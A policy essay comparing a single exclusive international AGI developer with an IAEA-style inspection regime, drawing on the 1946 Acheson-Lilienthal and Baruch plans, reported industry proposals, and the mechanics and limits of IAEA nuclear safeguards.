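# A single international AGI project compared with the IAEA: what an exclusive developer would need to succeed

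## Two models of international control: one builder or many inspected builders

Proposals for the international control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) divide roughly according to who may build it. Under the *monopoly model*, only one international body may carry out the dangerous activity, while under the *inspection model*, states or companies carry it out and an international body checks them. Both ideas date from the early nuclear age. In 1946 American officials proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would run the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry worldwide, but governments never created it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, follows the inspection model. States operate their own reactors and fuel plants, and the agency applies *safeguards*, its measures for verifying that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

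For AI, the dangerous activity is the development of systems more capable than today's. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people, and *superintelligence* is AI substantially better than humans at all mental tasks, though definitions of both vary. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many discuss the IAEA as a template, usually with long lists of reservations, and a few revisit the monopoly plans of the 1940s.

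### Who builds, who checks, who owns, who punishes

| | Monopoly model | Inspection model |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds | One international body | Many companies and states |
| Who checks | Member states watch the body; inspectors look for builders outside it | An international inspectorate checks each builder |
| Who owns the product | The body, on behalf of its members | Each builder, within the agreed rules |
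| Who punishes | Member states, against anyone who builds outside the body | Member states, usually after the inspectorate reports a breach |

Under the monopoly model, the *exclusive project* is the one permitted developer, and the *outside ban* is the prohibition on everyone else. Without the ban, the project is just another large laboratory. The monopoly model therefore still needs inspectors to make sure that nobody else builds in secret, but it changes what they have to determine. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Inspectors under the inspection model have to tell the two apart, whereas under an outside ban any large training run by anyone but the exclusive project is a violation,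 whatever its purpose.

The row on ownership shows the drawback of that simplicity. If one body holds the most powerful technology in the world, its members have to worry about the body itself and about the *host state*, the country where its facilities stand. Under the inspection model, ownership stays spread among many builders, but each is still under pressure to move faster than the others.

Many plans mix the two. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that major governments could set up a project that many current efforts would join. It also argued that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for any effort above a certain level of capability or computing resources. That authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and place restrictions on deployment and levels of security. Below the threshold, companies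 and open-source projects would continue without licences or audits. The post doesn't pair the joint project with a ban on development outside it, so it proposes at most half of the monopoly model.

### How a state makes bomb material

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms can split in an explosive chain reaction. In practice this means highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and obtaining enough of either is usually the hardest step for a country that wants a bomb.

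Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that bombs and most reactors depend on. Enrichment raises that share. Operators turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, cylinders that spin at very high speed. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis a little richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links thousands of them into cascades, in which each stage feeds the next. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent. The same types of centrifuge can produce both grades, which complicates any system of control. To make weapons-grade uranium, the operator runs them for longer and in a different configuration. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* cites this overlap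 between civilian and military use as a precedent for AI.

Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and it ends up in the spent fuel, mixed with unused uranium and intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing dissolves the spent fuel in acid and separates the plutonium chemically, behind heavy shielding. A country may do this to make new reactor fuel, but the same plant could supply a weapons programme.

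### How a company trains a frontier model

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models of its day, starts as a very long list of numbers, called *model weights*, with random values. In the main phase of training, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of words, then train the model further on tasks such as programming, where they can score its attempts. The finished model is the same list of numbers with useful values, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

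The arithmetic runs on *AI chips*, specialised processors that developers install by the thousand in data centres. The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (*FLOP*), each of them a single addition or multiplication. To estimate it, multiply the number of chips by their speed, by the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and by the time. Nvidia's H100, a common unit for counting AI chips, manages roughly 10^15 operations per second at its best. Ten thousand of them at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days give

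10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

A thousand H100s would reach the same total in about two and a half years. A *compute threshold* is a number of FLOP above which a training run needs permission or is banned. Regulators like compute thresholds because they can estimate chips, electricity and running time from outside a data centre, but they can't assess a model's abilities that way.

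### What chips share with uranium, and what weights do not

Fissile material is scarce and gets used up. A kilogram of enriched uranium in a bomb cannot also fuel a reactor, and if someone steals it, the owner's inventory comes up short. None of this holds for model weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft.

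*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats the publication of model weights as a serious limit on the nuclear analogy. If a developer publishes its weights, a person with moderate expertise in machine learning can skip the enormous cost of training, and nothing obviously comparable exists in nuclear proliferation. That person still needs chips to run the model, though far fewer than the developer needed to train it. Control over chips is therefore much more effective before a model is trained than after the developer has lost control of its weights.

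Even so, chips are the part of AI that most resembles uranium, and most plans for control begin with them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), both have civilian and military uses, require large investments, can be counted, and come from a concentrated supply chain with a few points at which governments can intervene. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes furthest, proposing that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Its main evidence is a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to create a model and the model's performance on standard benchmarks. That is a strong reason to monitor chips now, but a weaker guide to later years, because a correlation among past models doesn't show how much computing power a better training method will need. The computing power needed for a given ability is far less fixed than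 the amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb, which physics constrains.

The comparison also depends on which objects are matched. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares chips to centrifuges, data centres to enrichment plants, and data to the uranium passing through them. This version seems more accurate. Chips, like centrifuges, can be reused, so a government that hid ten thousand of them could carry out one training run after another until the hardware wore out.

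Chips are easier to smuggle than fissile material because they are not radioactive, so a border guard's radiation detector does not pick them up. But inspectors could find and monitor large data centres, as they could nuclear power plants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes backing an inspecting agency with an international agreement on chips, illustrates this with a photograph of a 960-megawatt campus of Amazon's cloud division next to a nuclear power plant.

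### Exclusivity, security, compliance, durability

Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences, because we can learn even from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI. Learning from it requires asking the same questions about every arrangement, whether it concerns uranium, satellites or AI. Four of these questions matter most for an exclusive project.

A body can become the exclusive builder because states agree by treaty to stay out, because it controls an input that everyone needs, because nobody can match its prices, or because someone stops its rivals by force. The order of events also matters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts prohibition first and introduces a globally monitored development project only later, as one of several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions.

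*Security* is the developer's ability to withstand theft, resist seizure by its host state, and keep control of its own systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that AI projects fall far short of the security needed to hold off a determined state. A single project would have fewer points of entry to guard, but a spy who got in would find everything in one place. The paper also points out that tight security restricts what other countries can see. An international project could hardly avoid this problem, and members without access would have to trust those who had it.

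*Compliance* means checking that members keep to the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a state may refuse to limit its own AI unless it can verify that others observe their limits, because limiting itself alone may put it at a strategic disadvantage. Under the monopoly model, the project needs assurance that no member is training a rival system at home, and the members need assurance that the project is doing what they agreed.

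The last question is *durability*, or why the arrangement lasted or failed. Hatz's review suggests several reasons why an AI arrangement may be hard to sustain. The technology may develop faster than the institutions that govern it, private companies build most of it, and no event has produced a consensus about the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Arrangements that depend on a group of technologically advanced states also tend to deepen the divide between members and outsiders, a complaint critics have long made about the nuclear regime.

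### Altman's three paths

The choice between the two models has come up at the companies it would affect. On 19 October 2026 The Information reported, in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Long Yue (龙玥) puts their number at two in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Other outlets have repeated The Information's story without sources of their own, so their coverage doesn't confirm it.

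Altman reportedly favoured an international organisation like the IAEA that would enforce safety standards. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con una sola empresa con todo el poder* (2026) adds that the organisation would audit the most powerful systems before release and control the world's use of computing power. Long Yue's fuller account of the meeting mentions neither role, so both details deserve some caution.

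Another path, the "Demis plan", is named after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It would merge the leading laboratories, or pool their output, in an institution like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. This institution would supply new models to the participating countries. None of these accounts mentions a ban on outside developers. A merger of the leaders would end the race among them, but a newcomer with enough chips could start another.

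The remaining path is the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, one developer is the first to build AI that can improve itself, grows rich from it, and uses the wealth to deprive all competitors of GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* quotes Altman as saying, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." Long Yue writes that Altman included it for completeness. The dominant firm and the merged laboratory both come close to a single builder, but they differ in who owns it and whether anyone else has consented.

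Altman's reported preference for an inspecting body fits what he and two colleagues published in 2023, which makes the story more believable. Inspection is also the option that most clearly lets OpenAI keep building its own models. He reportedly told staff that both the inspecting body and the merger would require large-scale coordination among companies or governments, that OpenAI could not let competitors gain on it in the meantime, and that it would have to decide within a year which option to promote.

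OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the largest builders, already plan a smaller scheme, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to be launched by early 2027. As Long Yue describes it, the authority would support independent evaluators inside each company and set rules for reporting incidents. This is inspection, so Infobae seems mistaken in calling it a reduced version of the merger. The companies would be founding their own inspectorate, and they still disagree about whether it should run safety tests itself or leave them to outside bodies.

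Public calls for control have become more urgent but do not agree on a model. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate protection required before each increase. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post does not specify what the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that exceeded the limit.

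## The 1946 plan for an Atomic Development Authority

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, US Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare an American position on the control of atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. They first tried to make an inspection system work, and expected to list options without recommending one. After seven weeks they agreed on a plan for a monopoly. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), which most historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report, sets out the plan.

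### Why the consultants gave up on inspection alone

The common proposal at the time was to outlaw atomic bombs, leave mines, reactors and enrichment plants under national control, and send inspectors to check for cheating. Barnard and colleagues unanimously rejected it because most of the steps to making a bomb are also steps to producing nuclear power. An inspector at a nationally controlled plutonium reactor would therefore have to determine what the owner intended to do with the plutonium, which no instrument can measure.

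The inspectors would also know less than the people they inspected. An agency that only policed a fast-changing technology would soon miss new routes to a bomb, because nobody can search for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. Good scientists would not want the job either. The consultants compared the likely recruits to Prohibition agents, and thought that inspection offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". A single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing gas through porous barriers, would need about 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question staff of every rank, keep track of where scientists worked, and probably watch students. The consultants expected Americans to resent this scrutiny as much as anyone.

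Their main argument, though, was political. If states may run dangerous plants, each will worry about what its rivals are doing in theirs, and that worry gives it a reason to start a secret programme. The rules would leave this rivalry in place, and inspectors would have to contain it.

This argument casts more doubt on whether inspection can guarantee compliance than on whether it is useful at all. The IAEA has operated alongside nationally controlled plants from the start. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the agency as a weaker version of the authority the consultants wanted.

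### A line between dangerous and safe work

The consultants proposed transferring all dangerous activities from states to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. They counted an activity as dangerous if the installation, as built or after subtle changes, would provide the raw material for a weapon, turn it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, or make the weapon itself. The Authority would therefore own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, mine and refine the ore, run the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. States and companies could use radioactive tracers, operate research reactors and, under licence, run power reactors on fuel leased from the Authority.

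Barnard and colleagues wrote that if only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium ore, then for anyone else "the mere fact of their mining or possessing it becomes illegal". An inspector who found another mine would not need to establish its purpose. Some inspection would still be necessary, and the Authority's geologists would need a right of access to any region. For other suspicious sites, the Authority might present its evidence to the International Court, which could then request that the state allow access. Barnard and colleagues did not explain what would happen if the state refused.

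The line between safe and dangerous work rested on technical assumptions that later proved unreliable. The Authority was to "denature" the leased fuel by mixing in material that made it useless for bombs. Removing that material would require a large, technically demanding plant, so turning the fuel of one diverted power reactor into a few weapons might take two or three years. The consultants therefore thought that about half of all nuclear power could come from national or private reactors, with the Authority's own plants generating the rest as a by-product.

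Within two weeks of the publication of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the State Department acknowledged questions about denaturing in a press notice, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called in scientists to assess how much safety it offered. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode's lessons for AI and similar technologies, write that denatured fuel of the kind the plan assumed is not technically possible. If so, the national power reactors would have counted as dangerous, and the Authority would have had to run far more of the industry. The consultants also counted on rich uranium ore being confined to a few places. Summerscales notes that by the 1950s prospectors had found enough of it elsewhere to make control of the mines unworkable.

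The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, so they gave the Authority the job of redrawing it. Anyone who bans AI training above a compute threshold likewise needs the power to change that threshold.

### Inspectors who also build

Under the consultants' plan, the people who designed the reactors and surveyed the ore, or their close colleagues, would also look for violations. The research was meant to attract scientists and teach them what an illegal project might look like. An engineer who visited a licensed power plant to help with its design would see more of it than a policeman would.

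The Authority could also design its operations to be easy for its own auditors to check. It might leave certain ore deposits unmined because their output was hard to account for, or choose an enrichment method because it was easy to monitor. Outside inspectors have to work with whatever plant the owner built.

Barnard and colleagues thought that ignorance about possible weapons was itself a danger, so the Authority would have to study atomic explosives, and nobody else could. The body meant to protect humanity from the bomb would therefore have run the only lawful bomb laboratory. To keep it accountable, they suggested an international staff and an overseeing body, perhaps the Security Council, which would supervise it roughly as congressional committees supervise American agencies. They left the details to a future charter. An exclusive AI project would need to develop this part of the 1946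 plan more than any other, because the AI it built would be far more powerful than its inspectors.

### Seizure as a warning

The Authority's plants would have to be on some country's territory, and the consultants didn't believe the Authority could defend them against the host state. They thought a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". They proposed instead to spread plants and stockpiles among countries so that no state would gain much by seizing those on its own soil. Countries would receive the dangerous plants based on strategic balance rather than their local need for electricity. A host could then choose the site and use the power.

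Seizure would also be obvious. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a state that took over a plant would need a year or more to produce enough weapons to influence a war, provided that the Authority had kept stockpiles small and designed its plants with this danger in mind. The time a violator needs to reach a forbidden capability after breaking the rules was later called *breakout time*. Other states could use the year to prepare their defences and take over the plants on their own territory.

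This arrangement would protect states from being left behind, but it wouldn't prevent an arms race. If the Authority collapsed, several powers would start that race from roughly the same position, each with a working plant. The consultants accepted this risk because the alternative was a race in which one side had a head start.

The plan's protection against seizure transfers poorly to AI. A country that seized an enrichment plant would still need a year to build weapons, which would give other countries warning. There would be no such delay if it seized a data centre holding the weights of a finished, dangerous model. Placing copies of the weights in several host states would restore the balance between them, but would also give thieves more targets.

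### Baruch's penalties and Gromyko's ban

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the commission on 14 June, kept the Authority and much of the reasoning behind it. Its main addition was a call for penalties, fixed in advance, for five offences, among them possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants and wilfully interfering with its work. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could normally veto such a penalty, but Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He wanted penalties to be imposed quickly because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had made secret preparations.

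Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch handed mining and refining back to private industry, but his speech is vaguer. In it, he proposed bringing uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion", with the form of control depending on the deposit.

Delegates applauded, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The clause, on which Baruch spent much of his negotiating effort, may also have been pointless. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was the threat of war, and a state can threaten war without a Security Council vote.

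Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to "ban production and utilization of atomic weapons" (quoted by the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith 1946). States would destroy their existing bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. One committee would arrange the exchange of scientific information and another would monitor compliance, both under the Security Council, where the permanent members would keep their veto. Gromyko left penalties to each country's own law, so the plan relied on governments to punish their own violations.

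### Who goes first

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First practical step | Control of uranium and thorium | Survey and control of uranium and thorium | Treaty banning atomic weapons |
| End of the American arsenal | At a stage left to negotiation | Once controls and penalties are in operation | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Response to a violation | States act on the warning | Penalties without a veto | National law, and a Security Council with a veto |
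| Most exposed if the plan collapses midway | Soviet Union | Soviet Union | United States |

Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign geologists while the United States still had its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States would have given up little in the early stages and could have withdrawn without losing much. Gromyko's sequence put the risk on the United States, which would have destroyed its arsenal before anyone could establish whether the Soviet Union was building one, which it was.

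Baruch inherited the American half of this deadlock. Barnard and colleagues had also put control of raw materials first. They gave assurances that the main facilities would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so that the country would be "in a favorable position" if the effort collapsed. Acheson's committee pointed out in its covering letter that the plan did not require America to stop making bombs when the Authority opened. Summerscales contrasts a report built on trust with Baruch's stern enforcement. That contrast is fair on penalties, but the two plans differed little on who would be exposed during the transition.

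The Americans would also have had to disclose some secret information early on, because other governments could not judge the plan without it. Acheson's committee estimated that this disclosure might save a capable state up to a year on a five-year bomb programme. Later stages would have required further disclosure.

The consultants treated most of the timetable as a separate matter for diplomats. They thought it could determine whether governments accepted the plan, but not whether the plan would work once accepted. This view is correct but incomplete, because a plan for mutual disarmament has to survive the period when one side has disarmed and the other has not. The consultants offered no schedule that both sides could have accepted.

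### The votes

On 30 December 1946, at Lake Success, New York, ten of the commission's twelve members voted to approve a report that closely followed the American proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported it from the commission's meeting that day.

Kihss thought the veto over punishment was the only major point still in dispute. Gromyko had by then conceded that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority, without a veto. But the same article shows that six months of talks had not changed the dispute over sequence. Gromyko demanded an early convention against atomic weapons, while the majority wanted any such ban to be part of the full control treaty.

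The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On 22 June 1948 nine of the council's eleven members voted for a resolution approving the commission's work. The Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against it, and the Soviet veto defeated it. The Soviet position had hardly changed by that November. A draft directive to the Soviet delegation, preserved in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, dismissed production quotas as useless without a prohibition of the weapons. The commission stopped work in 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August.

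### Explanations for the failure

Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was "a most essential part of a true answer", and the record since then supports him. The Soviet programme had sped up after Hiroshima, with help from espionage at Los Alamos, and it continued throughout the talks. Stopping it would have kept the Soviet Union behind the United States, which would still have had people who knew how to make bombs even if it gave up its own. The introduction to the University of Maryland's Soviet documents concludes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. A wish to keep foreign inspectors out of Soviet territory strengthened these motives, but it explains less by itself, given what Gromyko conceded about majority decisions.

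The Americans were not very eager either. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had given up hope by the middle of 1946 and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Baruch and his associates thought their plan was the most the country could safely offer. They preferred no deal to a more generous one because they expected America to remain dominant for decades without a deal.

The expectation that the American monopoly would last for decades was wrong, and secrecy made it hard to challenge. Groves usually estimated that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that the buying agency controlled 97 per cent of world output. Few people could check his claims, and he could answer critics by pointing out how little they knew. Truman got his belief in a long monopoly directly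 from Groves. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science administrators, had made a better estimate in 1944, when they wrote that other countries could catch up within four years. Zaidi and Dafoe also report a rough calculation that the Soviet economy of 1946 was about fourteen times the entire cost of the American bomb project, so the Soviet Union could afford a project of its own. If the American government had expected to lose its lead in 1949, it would have had much more reason to bargain in 1946.

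"Muddling through", as Zaidi and Dafoe call it, made things worse, though I doubt it decided the outcome. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy inside his department, after he had offended influential congressmen by leaving them out of an earlier initiative. Baruch may have altered the consultants' plan partly to avoid looking like their messenger boy. These motives help explain the form of the American offer, but the Soviet government would still have been building a bomb if the process had been tidier.

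Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from the plan. The most encouraging for supporters of an exclusive project is that a radical scheme can become official policy when a technology is spectacular enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. Hiroshima and the world war met both conditions. Several other lessons show how shallow such support can be. Hard-headed officials backed international control in 1946 because it was popular or gave them a bureaucratic advantage, and dropped it when relations with Moscow worsened. Revelations about Soviet spies turned much of the public against it within weeks. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that they know much more about its American half. They also note a difference that makes international control harder for AI. Further bombs add little once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, but nobody can yet see a point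 at which more capable AI stops being worth having. The leader in AI therefore has a stronger reason to keep its lead than the United States had in 1946.

### Could a better offer have succeeded?

Some evidence suggests that it could. The State Department's plan of December 1945 allowed later stages to begin before earlier ones were finished, which would have eased the problem of sequence. Byrnes presented it in Moscow, and Stalin agreed there to set up the UN commission. Summerscales reports that the Soviets were "cautiously interested" in the Acheson-Lilienthal report before they rejected Baruch's version. Oppenheimer complained that Washington had never taken the matter directly to the Soviet leadership and had relied on UN bodies without real diplomatic weight.

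None of this is strong evidence that the Soviets would have accepted a deal. Stalin gave up nothing by agreeing to a commission, and cautious interest in a plan may have reflected a wish to learn its technical contents. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that several causes were each enough to produce the failure. On their account, most historians think that Baruch offered what he believed the United States could safely concede, while Shane Maddock presents his plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. If Maddock is right, nobody ever tested what the Soviets would have accepted. Even so, historians believe that Moscow put forward its own plan without expecting anyone to accept it.

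A better offer could have avoided the dispute over the veto and made clearer which terms each side was refusing. But it could have succeeded only if the United States had been willing to disarm before it could inspect the Soviet Union, or if Stalin had been willing to halt his programme while the United States still had bombs. The surviving evidence suggests that both were unlikely. Earlier talks are a more interesting possibility, because in 1944 neither side had a weapon to give up. That year the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. They did not take his advice, so we cannot know how Stalin would have responded.

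## The IAEA: inspecting what states build

After the talks on the Baruch Plan collapsed, the great powers kept building bombs without international control. In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower presented a much smaller proposal, Atoms for Peace, to the UN General Assembly. Governments would give some of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for uses such as electricity and medicine. The proposal did not require any country to surrender weapons or open its bomb factories to inspection, so it avoided the dispute over who should disarm first.

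His motives were mixed. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that he wanted to share civilian technology and stop weapons from spreading. He also wanted to make nuclear development acceptable despite its risks, and to turn public attention from nuclear weapons to nuclear power.

Negotiators finished the agency's statute in 1956, and the IAEA began work in Vienna the following year. The fuel bank at the centre of Eisenhower's speech came to little, because the United States and the Soviet Union preferred to supply their partners directly and keep the influence this gave them. The agency's remaining work was to help states use nuclear technology and check that they did not put it to military use. At first it checked only particular reactors or shipments, often because the supplier had insisted. A country could therefore have one reactor under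 safeguards and another that inspectors had never visited. India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements of this limited kind, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, gave the agency its main task. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, these members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

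The five nuclear-weapon states accept far less inspection themselves. Each offers the agency a list of facilities, and the agency chooses some to inspect. They may also withdraw material from safeguards. Critics call the treaty discriminatory for this reason, and the complaint has grown as disarmament has stalled.

The NPT gave five states a legal monopoly on nuclear weapons, but it allows any member to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the means of making them, if it declares the plant and admits inspectors. In 1946 the American consultants had wanted to bar states from these activities. Röhrlich points out that most proliferation crises have centered on disagreements about where peaceful use ends, and that states adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. In 1968 most governments would not have given up enrichment, so a stricter treaty would probably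 have had far fewer members.

### A small agency with no power to punish

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies for AI agreements, describes how states govern the agency. A Board of Governors with 35 seats makes most of the important decisions. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22 for two-year terms. With the conference's approval, the Board chooses the Director General, who runs the inspectorate.

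No member of the Board has a veto, so a majority can find a state in breach of its obligations, as Baruch had wanted. But the Board cannot impose serious penalties. It can cut off the agency's own assistance and report the state to the UN Security Council. The Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto these measures.

The agency has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of just over €400 million a year, a little over a third of which goes to safeguards. Only about 300 staff are inspectors, roughly as many as the consultants of 1946 thought a single diffusion plant would need. The IAEA says safeguards funding has not kept pace with demand. Some of the most important work has relied on donations. In 2025 the IAEA put the cost of monitoring Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal at €10.4 million a year, of which voluntary contributions covered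 €4.6 million.

### From declaration to referral

Safeguards begin with a declaration. The state lists its nuclear material, describes every facility that handles it, and sends updates as material moves. Under the original rules, it did not have to describe a new plant until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A later rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the information as soon as the state decides to build the plant.

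Accounting comes next. The operator divides the facility into areas and keeps a ledger for each, much as a bank does for cash. At intervals, usually once a year, staff measure everything present and compare it with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The result is rarely zero at a plant that handles powders or liquids, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. A thief could hide a diversion within that discrepancy. He could also falsify records, replace real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection. The IAEA lists all of these methods in the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary.

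Seals and cameras guard against such tricks between visits. A broken seal shows that someone may have opened a container, and a camera records movements in a fuel store. If both are intact, inspectors do not need to measure the contents again. The agency calls this *continuity of knowledge*. If the agency loses it, inspectors have to re-establish how much material there is and where.

During an inspection, inspectors count items, weigh containers, take samples for laboratory analysis and compare the results with the state's reports. They also collect dust on cotton swipes, which can reveal particles of enriched uranium long after the material is gone. They follow up any anomaly, such as a damaged seal or a refusal of access. It may have an innocent cause, and most disputes end with an explanation.

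If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Director General reports to the Board. The Board can ask the state for more cooperation or vote to find it in *non-compliance*. It may refer the state to the Security Council at the time of that vote, years later, or never. For most countries, the process ends instead with an annual statement that the agency found no sign of diversion.

### How much, and how soon

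The agency measures its work against the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material with which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The figure allows for losses in manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb components, assuming that the workshops are ready and the other parts of the bomb have been tested. It bases its goals for timely detection on these estimates. The timeliness goals in the table come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary and apply where the agency has not concluded that a state has no undeclared activities.

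| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
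| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

For the most dangerous material, the agency's one-month detection goal is longer than the time a state needs to make weapon components. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the components two or three weeks before the month was up. The agency can therefore deter such a theft by making discovery likely, but it cannot promise a warning in time to stop it. Breakout time is long only when the state still has to enrich or reprocess the material.

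### Ten bombs inside the margin of error

An invented plant shows what accounting alone can achieve. Suppose that a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and that its measurements have an error of 1 per cent. The uncertainty is

8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg,

which at 8 kg each is ten significant quantities. If the books came up 30 kg short, the figures could not show whether someone had taken enough for three bombs or the instruments had merely misread. The size of the plant is realistic, since Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to separate about eight tonnes a year.

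A loss would have to be much larger than 80 kg to set off an alarm reliably. The agency's 2001 glossary sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less and counts a 90 per cent chance of detection as high. If 80 kg is one standard deviation of a single annual balance and the errors follow a normal curve, inspectors can raise the alarm only when the balance shows at least about 131 kg missing (1.64 × 80). A real loss must be another 1.28 standard deviations larger, or about 234 kg (29 significant quantities), to reach that threshold nine times in ten.

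More frequent measurement helps detect a sudden theft, because each monthly balance would cover about 667 kg, and 1 per cent of that is less than one significant quantity. It helps much less against a thief who takes 2 kg a month and has enough for three bombs after a year. Random errors partly cancel over twelve balances, but the error from an instrument that always reads slightly high does not. Better instruments would solve only part of the problem, since halving the error would still leave five significant quantities in doubt over a year.

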